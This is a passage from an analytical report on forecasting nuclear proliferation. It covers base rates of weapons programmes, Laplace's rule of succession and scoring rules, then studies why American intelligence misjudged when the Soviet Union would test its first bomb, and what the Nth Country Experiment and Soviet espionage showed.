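| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Success |
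| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 so far | Undecided |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Abandoned |

Three of the 17 programmes had succeeded within five years and seven within ten. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later have succeeded, and those three took about 17 years on average. Iran's outcome was undecided when Hymans wrote, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The History of Nuclear Proliferation* now ends its timeline with American and Israeli strikes on the country's nuclear sites.

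A new programme's estimated chance of success is therefore 59 percent if the early programmes count as comparable and 30 percent if they don't. Hymans thinks the later programmes did worse mainly because leaders in countries with weak institutions managed their scientists badly. If he is right, the kind of state matters more to a forecast than the date. The later programmes also faced more outside interference. For example, Israel bombed the building that was apparently meant to house Syria's reactor, so Syria's failure is weak evidence about whether its engineers could have succeeded.

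The dates are open to dispute. Counting from 1943, when Soviet physicists resumed their work on uranium, would make the Soviet programme six years long instead of four. Hymans dates India's success to its 1974 explosion, while Tetlock's group dates it to the declared tests of 1998. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* counts a country as a nuclear power only if it has a device it can deliver, whether or not it has tested one. Summaries of Bleek's paper also differ on the number of programmes launched, with one giving 17 and another 16. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold when the dates are changed. The fall in the success rate probably does hold, since Hymans reports the same basic trends in other lists of programmes.

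### Laplace's rule of succession

Sometimes a forecaster has no comparable cases and knows only that something has not happened in n attempts. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the chance that the next attempt succeeds, and Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989) sets out his reasoning. Laplace assumed that the attempts were independent, each with the same unknown chance of success p, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start.

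If the chance is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A run of failures is more probable when p is small, so each failure makes small values of p more believable. The chance of success on the next attempt is the average of p, with each value weighted by how well it accounts for the failures:

P(success next) = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp, with both integrals running from 0 to 1

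The lower integral equals 1/(n + 1). For the upper one, p(1 − p)ⁿ is the same as (1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, so it equals 1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2), or 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the upper by the lower leaves

P(success next) = 1/(n + 2)

A country that analysts have watched for ten years without seeing a test would therefore have a 1 in 12 chance, about 8 percent, of testing a bomb in the eleventh. By the same reasoning, after n failures, the chance that the failures continue through attempt N is (n + 1)/(N + 1). For the same country over the next ten years, n is 10 and N is 20, so the chance of no test is 11/21 and the chance of at least one is 10/21, or about 48 percent.

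Laplace illustrated his rule of succession with the sunrise. Counting 1,826,213 days of recorded history, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. Critics have long mocked him for this, but the rule is meant for someone who knows only the count, and Laplace added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood why the sun rises.

The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years and want the chance of one in the next ten. One treats the decade as a single attempt and gets 1/3, while the other treats it as ten yearly attempts and gets 10/21. Dividing the decade more finely brings the answer closer to one half. For an event that has not happened in T years, Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit, which gives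 a chance of t/(T + t) that the event happens in the next t years. For our ten-year-old record, the chance over the next ten years is 10/20, or 50 percent.

### Why early silence says little

Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of success is the same every year, which is not true of a weapons programme. Nobody finishes a bomb in the first year, but the rule gives a new programme a 50 percent chance of doing so, since 1/(0 + 2) is one half. Hymans's dates can be used to compare the rule with what happened.

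| Year of programme | Chance from Laplace's rule | Programmes still running | Successes that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 17 | 0 |
| 2 | 33 percent | 17 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 percent | 17 | 1 |
| 4 | 20 percent | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 17 percent | 15 | 1 |
| 6 | 14 percent | 14 | 2 |

The rule implies an 86 percent chance of success within six years, but only 5 of the 17 programmes, or 29 percent, succeeded that fast. Its yearly probability can also only fall until a success occurs, whereas the actual rate rose from zero in the first two years to about 14 percent in the sixth. The yearly rates are rough because there were so few programmes, but the early zeros reflect the time a country needs to build its plants.

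Suppose a programme needs at least three years before its first test, and analysts have seen no test after four. The first three years would have passed without a test however good the programme was, so only the fourth is evidence about its quality. An analyst who counts all four years as failures estimates a 1/6 chance of a test in the next year, while one who counts only the fourth estimates 1/3. Neither is a good forecast, since Hymans's rate for the fifth year is only 1 in 15. But the first analyst also mistakes a normal construction period for a sign that the project is in trouble.

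Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula is a poor guide when the record is still short and there is good reason to think success takes a long time. They recommend building that knowledge into the starting assumption. For nuclear programmes, that would mean starting from a record such as Hymans's and letting the chance of success vary with a programme's age.

Long records can mislead too. By 1997 Pakistan had existed for fifty years without testing a bomb, and Laplace's rule would have put the chance of a test in the next five years at 9 percent. The 11 experts whom Tetlock and colleagues questioned that year put it at 58 percent on average, and the 23 non-experts at 38 percent. Pakistan tested the following year. For most of those fifty years it had been unable to build a bomb, but by 1997 it needed only a political decision to test one. The experts knew this, while Laplace's rule used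 only the number of years without a test.

### Small chances over long periods

When the chance per year is roughly constant, a forecaster can work out the chance over a longer period by compounding. If the chance in one period is f, the chance that nothing happens in that period is 1 − f, and the chance that nothing happens in T periods in a row is (1 − f)ᵀ. So

P(at least once in T periods) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

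A country with a 2 percent chance each year of testing a bomb has about a 10 percent chance of testing one within five years and about a 40 percent chance within 25. In an example from Tetlock's group, if the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one war in a century would be 63.4 percent. Adding the yearly chances would wrongly give 100 percent, and averaging them would wrongly give 1 percent.

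The same researchers tested whether their forecasters compounded correctly by calculating what each person's five-year forecast implied for 10 and 25 years. A forecaster who says 10 percent for five years and expects nothing else to change should say 19 percent for 10 years and 41 percent for 25. Most people who started at 10 percent or more raised their estimates by less than this formula implies. The nuclear experts came closest to it. The researchers suggest that people adjust their first number too little, a familiar finding in psychology.

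Another possible explanation is that the forecasters did not think the risk was constant. South Korea, Iraq and Syria had all given up trying to build a bomb within ten years of starting, so a country that has not tested one by then may be about to give up too. The researchers think this explanation fits some periods of history, but not the years from 1997 to 2022.

The 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation were already about 6 points too high, so fully compounding the risk over the longer period would have made them less accurate on average. The forecasters had started with estimates that were too high but raised them too little for longer periods, and these two mistakes partly cancelled out.

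Compounding a probability of zero gives zero, however long the period. In this study, 65 percent of all judgments were zero, because the scale had no step between zero and 10 percent and the researchers told people to round down if the chance felt closer to zero.

### What a forecast of zero costs

Under the Brier score, rounding a small true chance f down to zero raises the average penalty by only f², which is less than a thousandth of a point for a 3 percent chance. The logarithmic score penalizes this rounding much more heavily. It gives a forecast of f a penalty of −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. Because −ln(f) grows without limit as f approaches zero, a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens.

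Take 100 countries, of which three go on to build a bomb. One forecaster gives every country a 3 percent chance, and another gives every country zero. Under the Brier score the first gets

(3 × 0.97² + 97 × 0.03²) / 100 = 0.0291

and the second gets (3 × 1²) / 100 = 0.03. The difference is too small for anyone to notice. Under the logarithmic score the first gets

(3 × 3.507 + 97 × 0.0305) / 100 = 0.135

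and the second gets an infinite penalty.

| Chance given to each country | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 0.0291 | 0.135 |
| 1 percent | 0.0295 | 0.148 |
| One in a million | 0.0300 | 0.414 |
| Zero | 0.0300 | Infinite |

A forecaster who says 1 percent when the true probability is 3 percent does only slightly worse on either measure than one who says 3 percent. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes forecasters who in effect rule out something that then happens. The American analysts of the 1960s would have done very badly on it, since three of the 35 events they gave no chance happened.

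To apply the logarithmic score, Tetlock's group had to replace every zero with 1 percent. This was fair, since their scale had forced people to round, but it shows a weakness of the score. The penalty depends heavily on the number that replaces zero, and one missed event can outweigh a hundred good forecasts.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the forecasts are for. In 1997 the researchers also asked the same people for the chance of nuclear war within ten years. The nuclear experts said 5 percent and the others said 13 percent, and the experts scored better because no war came. If there had been a war by 2007, the experts would have scored worse on both measures, with a logarithmic penalty of 3.21 against 2.63 for the others. The researchers recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes because it gives forecasters a strong reason not to dismiss them. A government that would have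 years to respond to a new nuclear power might reasonably prefer the Brier score.

### The case for starting with the base rate

Most candidates never do what forecasters fear, and forecasters who ignore this raise false alarms. Suppose that 2 out of 100 countries have a secret weapons programme. Analysts look for a warning sign, such as a hidden purchase of heavy water, that appears in 90 percent of countries with a programme and 10 percent of those without one. The sign would produce about two correct alarms and ten false ones, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. If half of the 100 countries had programmes, nine in ten alarms would be correct.

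Officials seem to believe too easily that something is true. Friedman analysed more than 60,000 probability estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials, most of them from NATO countries. When they were 90 percent sure a statement was true, it was true 57 percent of the time. When they gave a statement a 10 percent chance, it was true 32 percent of the time. They were overconfident in both cases, but more so when they thought a statement was likely to be true. Friedman thinks the same habit may help explain why officials overrate the chance that the status quo will change.

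This evidence is indirect, because the officials were mostly answering quick questions about current facts, such as how much NATO members spend on defence. The 32 percent figure is also a reason for caution about using base rates to dismiss a newcomer, because it means officials were also too quick to rule things out. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' mistakes reduced the officials' overconfidence and improved their average Brier score from 0.291 to 0.274, but they would still have done better, with a score of 0.25, by answering 50 percent every time.

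Experts on nuclear weapons have often ignored the record of slow and failed programmes. Hymans quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who predicted in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even countries with little industry would find a bomb easy to make. A few years later he expected an organisation other than a government to acquire one in the 1980s or 1990s. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American weapons programme, wrote that any well-industrialised society with enough determination could build a bomb in less than three years. None of the 17 programmes in Hymans's list built a bomb that fast. Hymans argues that such exaggerations are harmful because they encourage wars like the one in Iraq.

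These arguments support starting with a base rate, but they do not settle how far to move from it given evidence about a particular country. Tetlock and colleagues suggest four questions that might account for most of what the experts knew: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels that its survival is at risk, whether alliances or treaties would reassure it, and whether sanctions, military strikes or offers of help could persuade it to stop. A country for which the answers are yes, yes, no and no should get a much higher estimate than the average candidate. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and have not tested it.

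Analysts in 1997 could have answered most of these questions about Pakistan from public sources. Analysts assessing Israel in 1959 would have got the first question wrong, and the base rate for countries without a programme would have seemed to support their answer.

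## The Soviet bomb and the uranium assumption

American analysts in the late 1940s could judge the Soviet Union without a base rate because they knew it was trying to build a bomb, and many of them had come from the American bomb project. They estimated how much uranium the Soviets had and compared the Soviet programme with the American one to work out when the first Soviet bomb would be ready. The date they thought most probable was almost four years too late. Their surviving reports and one analyst's recollections show where the calculation went wrong.

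### How the estimate changed

The first forecast took up one paragraph of a report on Soviet weapons dated 31 October 1946. It came from the Office of Reports and Estimates, the analytical office of the organisation that became the CIA the following year. The analysts thought the Soviet Union would probably be able to produce a bomb "at some time between 1950 and 1953", and warned that any estimate looking ten years ahead was "at best educated guesswork". Steury, a CIA historian, has traced how they revisited the question over the next three years.

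| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviets tested their bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these reports. The analysts' 1946 range had begun only four months after that date, and further work moved their forecast further from it.

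The changes rested on little new evidence. In December 1947 the analysts wrote that they could not estimate a probable date. Seven months later, in the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, they gave President Truman a date but told him that nothing they had learned required a change in their argument. They had heard that slow progress had seriously disturbed "the highest Soviet authority" in the summer of 1947, but a leader can be impatient with a project that is going well. The analysts also reported in the memorandum that the Soviets had more uranium than previously thought. They therefore raised their estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could have by 1955, to at most 20 if the first came in 1953 and at most 50 if it came in 1950. They did not treat the extra uranium as a reason to expect the first bomb before 1953.

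One CIA office was still giving the mid-1953 date on 20 September (Burr, 2009). The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), a memorandum of 25 October, made the correction. The agency now reasoned that the Soviets must have had at least one reactor making plutonium since about October 1948. The memorandum compared the test only with the earliest date in the old estimate, mid-1950, and left out mid-1953.

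In July 1948, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee forecast that the Soviets would have a bomb by January 1951. Like the Americans, it reasoned mainly from a shortage of uranium. Steury does not specify whether January 1951 was the earliest date or the most likely one. If it was the earliest, it was six months later than the Americans' earliest date. If it was the most likely, it was two and a half years before the Americans' most likely date of mid-1953, so the shortage alone cannot explain the American forecast.

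Some of the most senior Americans expected the Soviets to take much longer to build a bomb. General Groves predicted 20 years, and Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*. Houghton, a historian at the International Spy Museum in Washington, traces Groves's confidence to what American industrialists told him in May and June 1945. An official of the chemical company DuPont, which had built an ammonia plant in Moscow, recalled workers so unskilled that they let the machinery "pound itself to death". James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant that enriched uranium by gas diffusion. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, thought they would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the American one at Hanford, assuming they already had the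 basic plans.

Carpenter came closest. The Soviets tested a plutonium bomb four years and three months after he spoke, and the CIA later estimated that their reactor had been running for most of a year by then. Groves took the gloomier advice. In June 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the Americans had sent them complete blueprints in 1945. He illustrated the work involved by noting that the gas diffusion plant alone had required 12,000 construction drawings. But the Americans had built enrichment plants and plutonium reactors at the same time, and a country needs only one of these for its first bomb. Groves was estimating how long the Soviets would take to copy the whole American project. Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent will do things the way you did.

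### Where the year 1953 came from

The analysts had hoped to follow the Soviet programme through scientific papers and a few secret sources. By March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that they received nothing of scientific value from the Soviet Union. The analysts therefore relied on what they could measure from outside, such as industrial capacity, the size of known facilities and, above all, uranium.

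Their reasoning is the first full example of a bottleneck assumption in this history. They concluded that the Soviet programme had to be slow because a bomb needs uranium, the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the United States and its partners controlled most of the rest. There was evidence for each step. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore (at least half uranium), while the Soviets often had to work with ore containing 1 or 2 percent. The Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body, had quickly gained control of sources elsewhere. The shortage did slow the Soviet programme.

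The analysts underestimated Soviet uranium reserves because they relied on geological surveys made before the war. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals. Western intelligence had no direct evidence of these deposits, though it knew that a former director of Czechoslovakia's uranium mines was prospecting for the Soviets near Tashkent.

The Soviets had also gained mines by occupying territory. In its comments on the July 1949 estimate, the State Department put Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, including 470 to 700 tons from outside the country, mostly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. A survey of the Soviet Union itself would therefore have missed more than four-fifths of the estimated production. The analysts knew this, but expected the Saxon deposits to run out within about a year.

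Analysts also believed that embargoes were holding the Soviets back. In his memoir *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, recalls that the Americans put vacuum pumps on the "COCOM" list in April 1946, which blocked an order that a Soviet trading company had just placed in New York. In mid-1947 the American command in Germany also stopped shipments of pumps and special steel to the Soviet zone. Lowenhaupt's quotation marks around "COCOM" apparently mean that the name is shorthand for an American list. Western governments did not set up COCOM, the committee that coordinated their export controls, until November 1949, after the Soviet test. The memoir may be why Steury, who draws on it, mistakenly writes that COCOM restricted all equipment that might help to produce uranium after April 1946.

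The controls of 1946 and 1947 were therefore narrower than Steury's account implies. In a March 1948 report, the CIA nevertheless judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory equipment. Steury thinks this belief probably explains why the analysts let the expected date slip to 1953 or beyond. Looking back, Lowenhaupt could not tell how much the controls had slowed the Soviets, if at all, but he was sure they had forced Soviet industry to make a wider range of goods for itself.

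The bottleneck assumption also led analysts to discount other evidence. They knew that the Soviets had recruited leading German specialists, including Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made uranium metal for the German atomic project. They learned from Riehl's letters home, and from a physicist the Soviets had interviewed for a job, that Riehl was producing uranium at Elektrostal, a town about 40 miles east of Moscow. The analysts concluded that the lack of good ore cancelled any advantage the Soviets might have gained from German scientists or from spying on the American project.

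### Calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, told Western intelligence in Berlin that his plant had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Trucks took it to Berlin every afternoon for shipment to the Soviet Union. He believed that calcium slowed down atomic processes, but Lowenhaupt and his colleagues knew that German chemists had used it during the war to turn uranium oxide into uranium metal, the fuel for a reactor.

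By mid-January 1947 they had confirmed that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, distilled to purify it. They checked whether anyone could want so much pure calcium for another purpose. American firms made three to five tons a year for uses other than atomic energy. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of less pure calcium for radio tubes, and another 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. The purity mattered because even traces of elements such as boron absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. By late 1947 a laboratory in Iowa had analysed samples from Bitterfeld and found them good enough for American reactors. A source inside the plant had also supplied documents showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July.

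That much calcium could produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts estimated that the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. At 60 tons a month, the Soviets would have used up all of this in less than four years. Either they were building factories they could not keep supplied, or they had more uranium than the surveys suggested.

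The analysts thought the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, as much as two of the American reactors at Hanford. But they estimated that the Soviets had too little ore to keep such a large project running, so they concluded that the programme was going badly. Lowenhaupt, who helped to write the report, later called this "hubris". It had not occurred to any of them that Soviet planners might know their own supplies better than Americans did.

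Steury suggests that analysts trained as scientists may have been uncomfortable with information from spies. This explanation fits the case poorly, because the information included chemical analyses, design reports and shipping records, and the people who collected it also wrote the estimate. Intelligence officers took the calcium seriously enough to plan sabotage. In 1948 the British and Americans prepared to have an agent at Bitterfeld add a form of boron to the calcium, which would ruin uranium made with it, but the plant stopped distilling calcium for a year and the agent lost his nerve.

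Analysts' two estimates of the Soviet uranium supply conflicted until the test. In mid-1949 they calculated that the 680 tons of distilled calcium the Soviets had stockpiled could yield 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but their ore figures implied a probable 850 tons and at most 1,320. They concluded that one possibility was a single Hanford-size reactor and another was a heavy-water reactor.

The analysts probably would not have got the date right just by believing the calcium evidence, because it showed how large the programme was, and a large programme can still start late. The first Soviet production reactor had a power of only 100 megawatts, so the analysts had not underrated its size. But the calcium evidence should have made them doubt that a shortage of ore was holding the programme back.

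Even the low ore figure gave no good reason to expect a late first bomb. The 514 tons of oxide that the Soviets already had in 1947 contained about 436 tons of uranium. The analysts reckoned that reactors on the scale suggested by the calcium needed about 200 tons of uranium, and that each ton would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. One load would therefore yield 40 to 80 kilograms, compared with about 6 in the Nagasaki bomb. A small reserve limited the number of bombs the Soviets could build in the 1950s far more than the date of the first one. The first bomb required refined metal and a working reactor, and the calcium was direct evidence that the Soviets were refining metal.

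### Judging the Soviets by the American timetable

The analysts had no Soviet schedule, so they used the American one. Steury thinks this was a mistake, because American experience did not provide "a valid timeline" for the Soviet programme. The American schedule did not account for what the Soviets gained from American publications, spies, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb could work. But the dates that later came out suggest that the schedule was accurate.

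| | First reactor started | First bomb tested | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 December 1942 | 16 July 1945 | 957 |
| Soviet Union | 25 December 1946 | 29 August 1949 | 978 |

Lowenhaupt takes the Soviet reactor date from a history published in Moscow in 1967. The two intervals, 31 and 32 months, differ by three weeks.

In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. They added the 31 months that the Americans had needed from that point to build a bomb and reached January 1950, which they called "the absolute lower limit". If they had known that the Soviet reactor had started at Christmas 1946, the same calculation would have given early August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test. By 1948 they generally felt that the reactor had started in mid- to late 1947. Counting 31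 months from the end of that year gives mid-1950, the earliest date they gave Truman for a Soviet bomb.

The Soviet calcium orders held a clue to the reactor's true starting date. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld purity requirements that they had evidently worked out from theory. In February 1947 they replaced these with more realistic ones, a change Lowenhaupt later attributed to experience with the new reactor. At the time, he and his colleagues thought the Soviets had taken measurements on a mock-up about a tenth of full size. If they had guessed that a reactor was running by February, applying the American timetable would have given September 1949 for the first bomb. But the change was weak evidence for such a guess, and they understood it only after they knew when the reactor had started.

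The late starting point explains only part of the error. The test came about 46 months before mid-1953, the analysts' most probable date, and about 10 months before mid-1950, their earliest. A better guess about the reactor would have removed those 10 months of error. The analysts added the other 36 because they expected shortages to make the Soviets slower than the Americans had been.

A match between two countries' intervals proves little, because it could be chance. The Soviets had help that the Americans had lacked, but their industry was weaker and war had damaged their country. These differences may have roughly cancelled out. If so, Steury would be right about what the timetable left out, but the omission did no harm in this case.

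For other countries, the American timetable would have been a good lower limit but a poor forecast, because no later programme on Hymans's list was faster and most of those that succeeded took at least twice as long. The analysts of 1947 sensibly used the timetable as a limit, but they counted from too late a date.

The American example misled the analysts more seriously about the kind of reactor to expect. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, usually heavy water or very pure graphite. The July 1949 estimate rested on what the State Department called definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. There were "not even low grade rumors" that the Soviets were making or buying suitable graphite, although the analysts did not rule it out. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951.

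The Soviets had in fact chosen graphite. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet programme, told Stalin in 1946 that graphite would be quicker. The strict purity requirements for the calcium also suggested graphite, because heavy-water reactors tolerate many more impurities. Lowenhaupt supposes that he and his colleagues missed this because the Americans, once they could make very pure uranium, used it in both kinds of reactor, and his team expected the Soviets to do the same.

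### Contempt, bureaucracy, neglect and secrecy

Many Americans had a low opinion of the Soviet Union. Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, at first refused to believe the evidence of the Soviet test. Yet Soviet physicists had a good record before the war. According to Time, they were running the European continent's first cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, in Leningrad before 1940.

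Contempt explains Groves's 20 years and Truman's "never" better than it explains the CIA's estimate. The analysts allowed that the Soviets might match the American pace, and their most probable date was some twelve years earlier than Groves's. The State Department noted that the military planners who used the estimates preferred to be safe, so the analysts had assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. Even so, the date they forecast was too late. Contempt may still have contributed to the 36 months they added for Soviet difficulties. Analysts who thought Soviet industry was backward would expect a slow programme, as would analysts who thought materials were scarce, and the documents do not separate the two beliefs.

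Houghton later put more weight on organisation. In his 2019 book *The Nuclear Spies*, he argued that American intelligence succeeded against Germany because Groves controlled all of it, and failed against the Soviet Union because the government broke up that system after the war. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues reject this in *Book Review Roundtable*. Timothy McDonnell points out that the Americans became sure there was no German bomb only when invading armies let them question German scientists and inspect their laboratories, which was impossible in the Soviet Union. Joshua Rovner argues that stronger central control would only have consolidated the wrong beliefs, because no agency had a better estimate to share.

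The documents support Rovner. The State, Army and Air Force intelligence agencies and the Atomic Energy Commission all endorsed the July 1948 estimate, and a joint committee that also included the Navy wrote the July 1949 one. The agencies agreed on this date, though they disagreed about many other things. Better coordination might have led someone to compare the calcium with the ore more critically, but the June 1947 report had already considered both and still based its estimate on the ore.

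Some people outside the agencies made better forecasts. Nancy Gallagher notes that several scientists and diplomats predicted in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949. She argues that Groves and his allies deliberately kept such people out because they wanted the United States to keep its monopoly rather than negotiate international control of atomic energy, and the expectation of a slow Soviet programme strengthened their case. This would explain why the scientists had so little influence, but it does not show that they had a reliable method. Guesses in 1945 ran from four years to never, so someone was likely to be right. In the scientists' favour, many of them knew Soviet physicists, and as a group they came closer than the industrialists and generals.

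Neglect only partly explains the mistaken forecast. Steury finds that the Office of Reports and Estimates wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. Its analysts were busy with the Berlin blockade and the Italian elections. But specialists such as Lowenhaupt worked on the question continuously and produced regular reports, and the general analysts repeated their figures. Neglect helps explain why the office was still quoting a forecast of mid-1953 on 20 September 1949, but not how the specialists arrived at that date.

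Secrecy made forecasting harder. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes how the Soviets put their main nuclear plants in closed cities that appeared on no map, censored the residents' letters and gave uranium code names such as "lead" and "tar". They built their first plutonium works beside a lake partly because steam from cooling towers might have revealed it. An analyst who cannot see a programme should be less certain about when it will succeed, but has no reason to expect it to be late. Secrecy hid the first reactor and the choice of graphite, and the analysts relied instead on assumptions about scarcity that made the programme look slow.

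Secrecy also hid the programme's early start. Kurchatov's programme began in February 1943, but after the war the analysts believed that the Soviets had no coordinated plan in August 1945 and had decided on one in about January 1946. The CIA accepted 1943 as the presumed starting date only after the test. The Nuclear Museum describes the wartime programme as "puny", with about twenty physicists, but the programme gave the Soviets people who already understood the problem when Stalin sped up the work in 1945.

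American intelligence had made the opposite mistake during the war, when it overestimated Germany's bomb programme. Rovner recounts that Groves and his staff repeatedly played down signs that the Germans had no serious programme. When German physicists kept publishing the kind of research that the Americans were censoring, his staff took it for deception. Rovner considers this reasonable, since a false alarm would do little harm in a war the Allies were already fighting, while missing a German bomb could have been disastrous. Groves and his staff also admired German science, as most American physicists did. Many scientists thought that dictatorship gave Germany an advantage, yet a few years later Americans commonly expected it to hold the Soviet Union back.

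## Why following is faster than leading

The follower's advantage is the time and cost an actor saves by coming second, because the leader has shown what works. The American analysts who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 knew the Soviets were repeating what the United States had already done, but they thought a shortage of ore would cancel this advantage.

A follower knows that the goal is reachable, so it does not risk a fortune on something that may be impossible. It can read what the leader has published and may be able to steal the rest. It can buy equipment the leader had to invent and skip methods the leader tried and dropped.

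"Faster" here means faster than the same country would have been if no other country had built a bomb first. No follower has built one in less time than the Americans took, but the Americans were very rich and working at wartime speed. Nobody can measure the advantage directly, because we can't observe how long the Soviet Union or Pakistan would have taken if they had gone first.

### The Nth Country Experiment

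In the spring of 1964, months before China's first test, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists to design a bomb without secret information. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and American analysts had begun to worry about the "Nth country" that might come next. The National Security Archive published newly declassified records of this Nth Country Experiment on 23 January 2025.

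David Pipkorn and David Dobson had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. They could use only open literature and unclassified computing and technical help. They held security clearances because American law treats a new weapon design as secret from the start, but they had to avoid classified information. They had to communicate with the committee overseeing them in writing, so that nobody could guide them with "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

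The laboratory had planned for one year, the length of the physicists' appointments. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966 and staged a hypothetical test in April 1967, three years after they started. A State Department official told colleagues that the two had worked only part-time. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at Livermore, told the physicists that their bomb would have worked. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

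The physicists compared themselves with the scientists at wartime Los Alamos, which had far more people, including some of the world's best physicists, and the urgency of war. But the later physicists already knew that a bomb could be built, and they could draw on two decades of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors.

The experiment did not test whether a country could make the explosive material, because the physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had it, along with laboratories and factories. An appendix on costs listed plutonium production as the major expense, at about $60 million to build the plants and $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff. By comparison, the design had taken three person-years. The physicists also did not have to build the weapon, which takes practical skills that they could not get from a library. Frank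 thought that even a stolen set of official blueprints would pass on only some basic facts.

He also doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American PhDs in their field. No other team tried the task without the published literature, so the experiment could not show how much time the literature saved. It did show that by 1967 a small group of very good physicists could design a bomb from open sources, so when a newcomer could build one depended mainly on how soon it could make the fissile material.

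### What spying gave the Soviet Union

Soviet physicists worked from published papers and from secret reports that spies in the British and American projects sent them. The most important reports came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos.

Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the spying. Carnegie Corporation (1995), drawing on the historian David Holloway, reports that he instead suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, which the other physicists then pursued independently. The stolen reports therefore helped them avoid some dead ends, but the physicists still had to do the research themselves. Repeating the work took time, but it protected them against false information that a rival might have planted.

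For most of the war, the intelligence reports did little to speed up the Soviet project. Stalin, his police chief Lavrentiy Beria and his foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov were well informed about the American project, but felt no urgency even when the first American test was close. A KGB officer blamed this on Beria's doubts. The Soviet physicists were also short of materials. A reviewer of Holloway's work in The New York Review of Books notes that a graphite reactor needed much more uranium than they could get, and that they had no heavy water for a heavy-water reactor.

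According to a review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had suddenly vanished from American publications, which suggested that the Americans were working on a bomb.

Holloway writes that Stalin launched a crash programme only after Hiroshima, which showed that a bomb could be built. If so, the biggest acceleration came from a fact the Americans had announced to the whole world. But Hiroshima also gave Stalin a much stronger motive, and it is hard to separate the effect of knowing a bomb was possible from the effect of facing a rival who had one.

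How much time the spying saved depends on whether designing the bomb or producing the plutonium took longer. A review of *Stalin and the Bomb* describes the device tested in August 1949 as "Fuchs's recipe". If Soviet physicists would otherwise have spent years on their own design, Fuchs saved them those years.

But Soviet physicists could do a good deal themselves. In an interview for the Nuclear Museum, Holloway explains that before Germany invaded in June 1941 they had calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of material. Two refugee physicists in Britain had reached a similar figure in 1940, when others still estimated that it would take tons. If Kurchatov's team could have had its own design ready by the time the reactor had made enough plutonium, the stolen design hardly changed the date of the first test. Its main value would have been in making that test less likely to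 fail.

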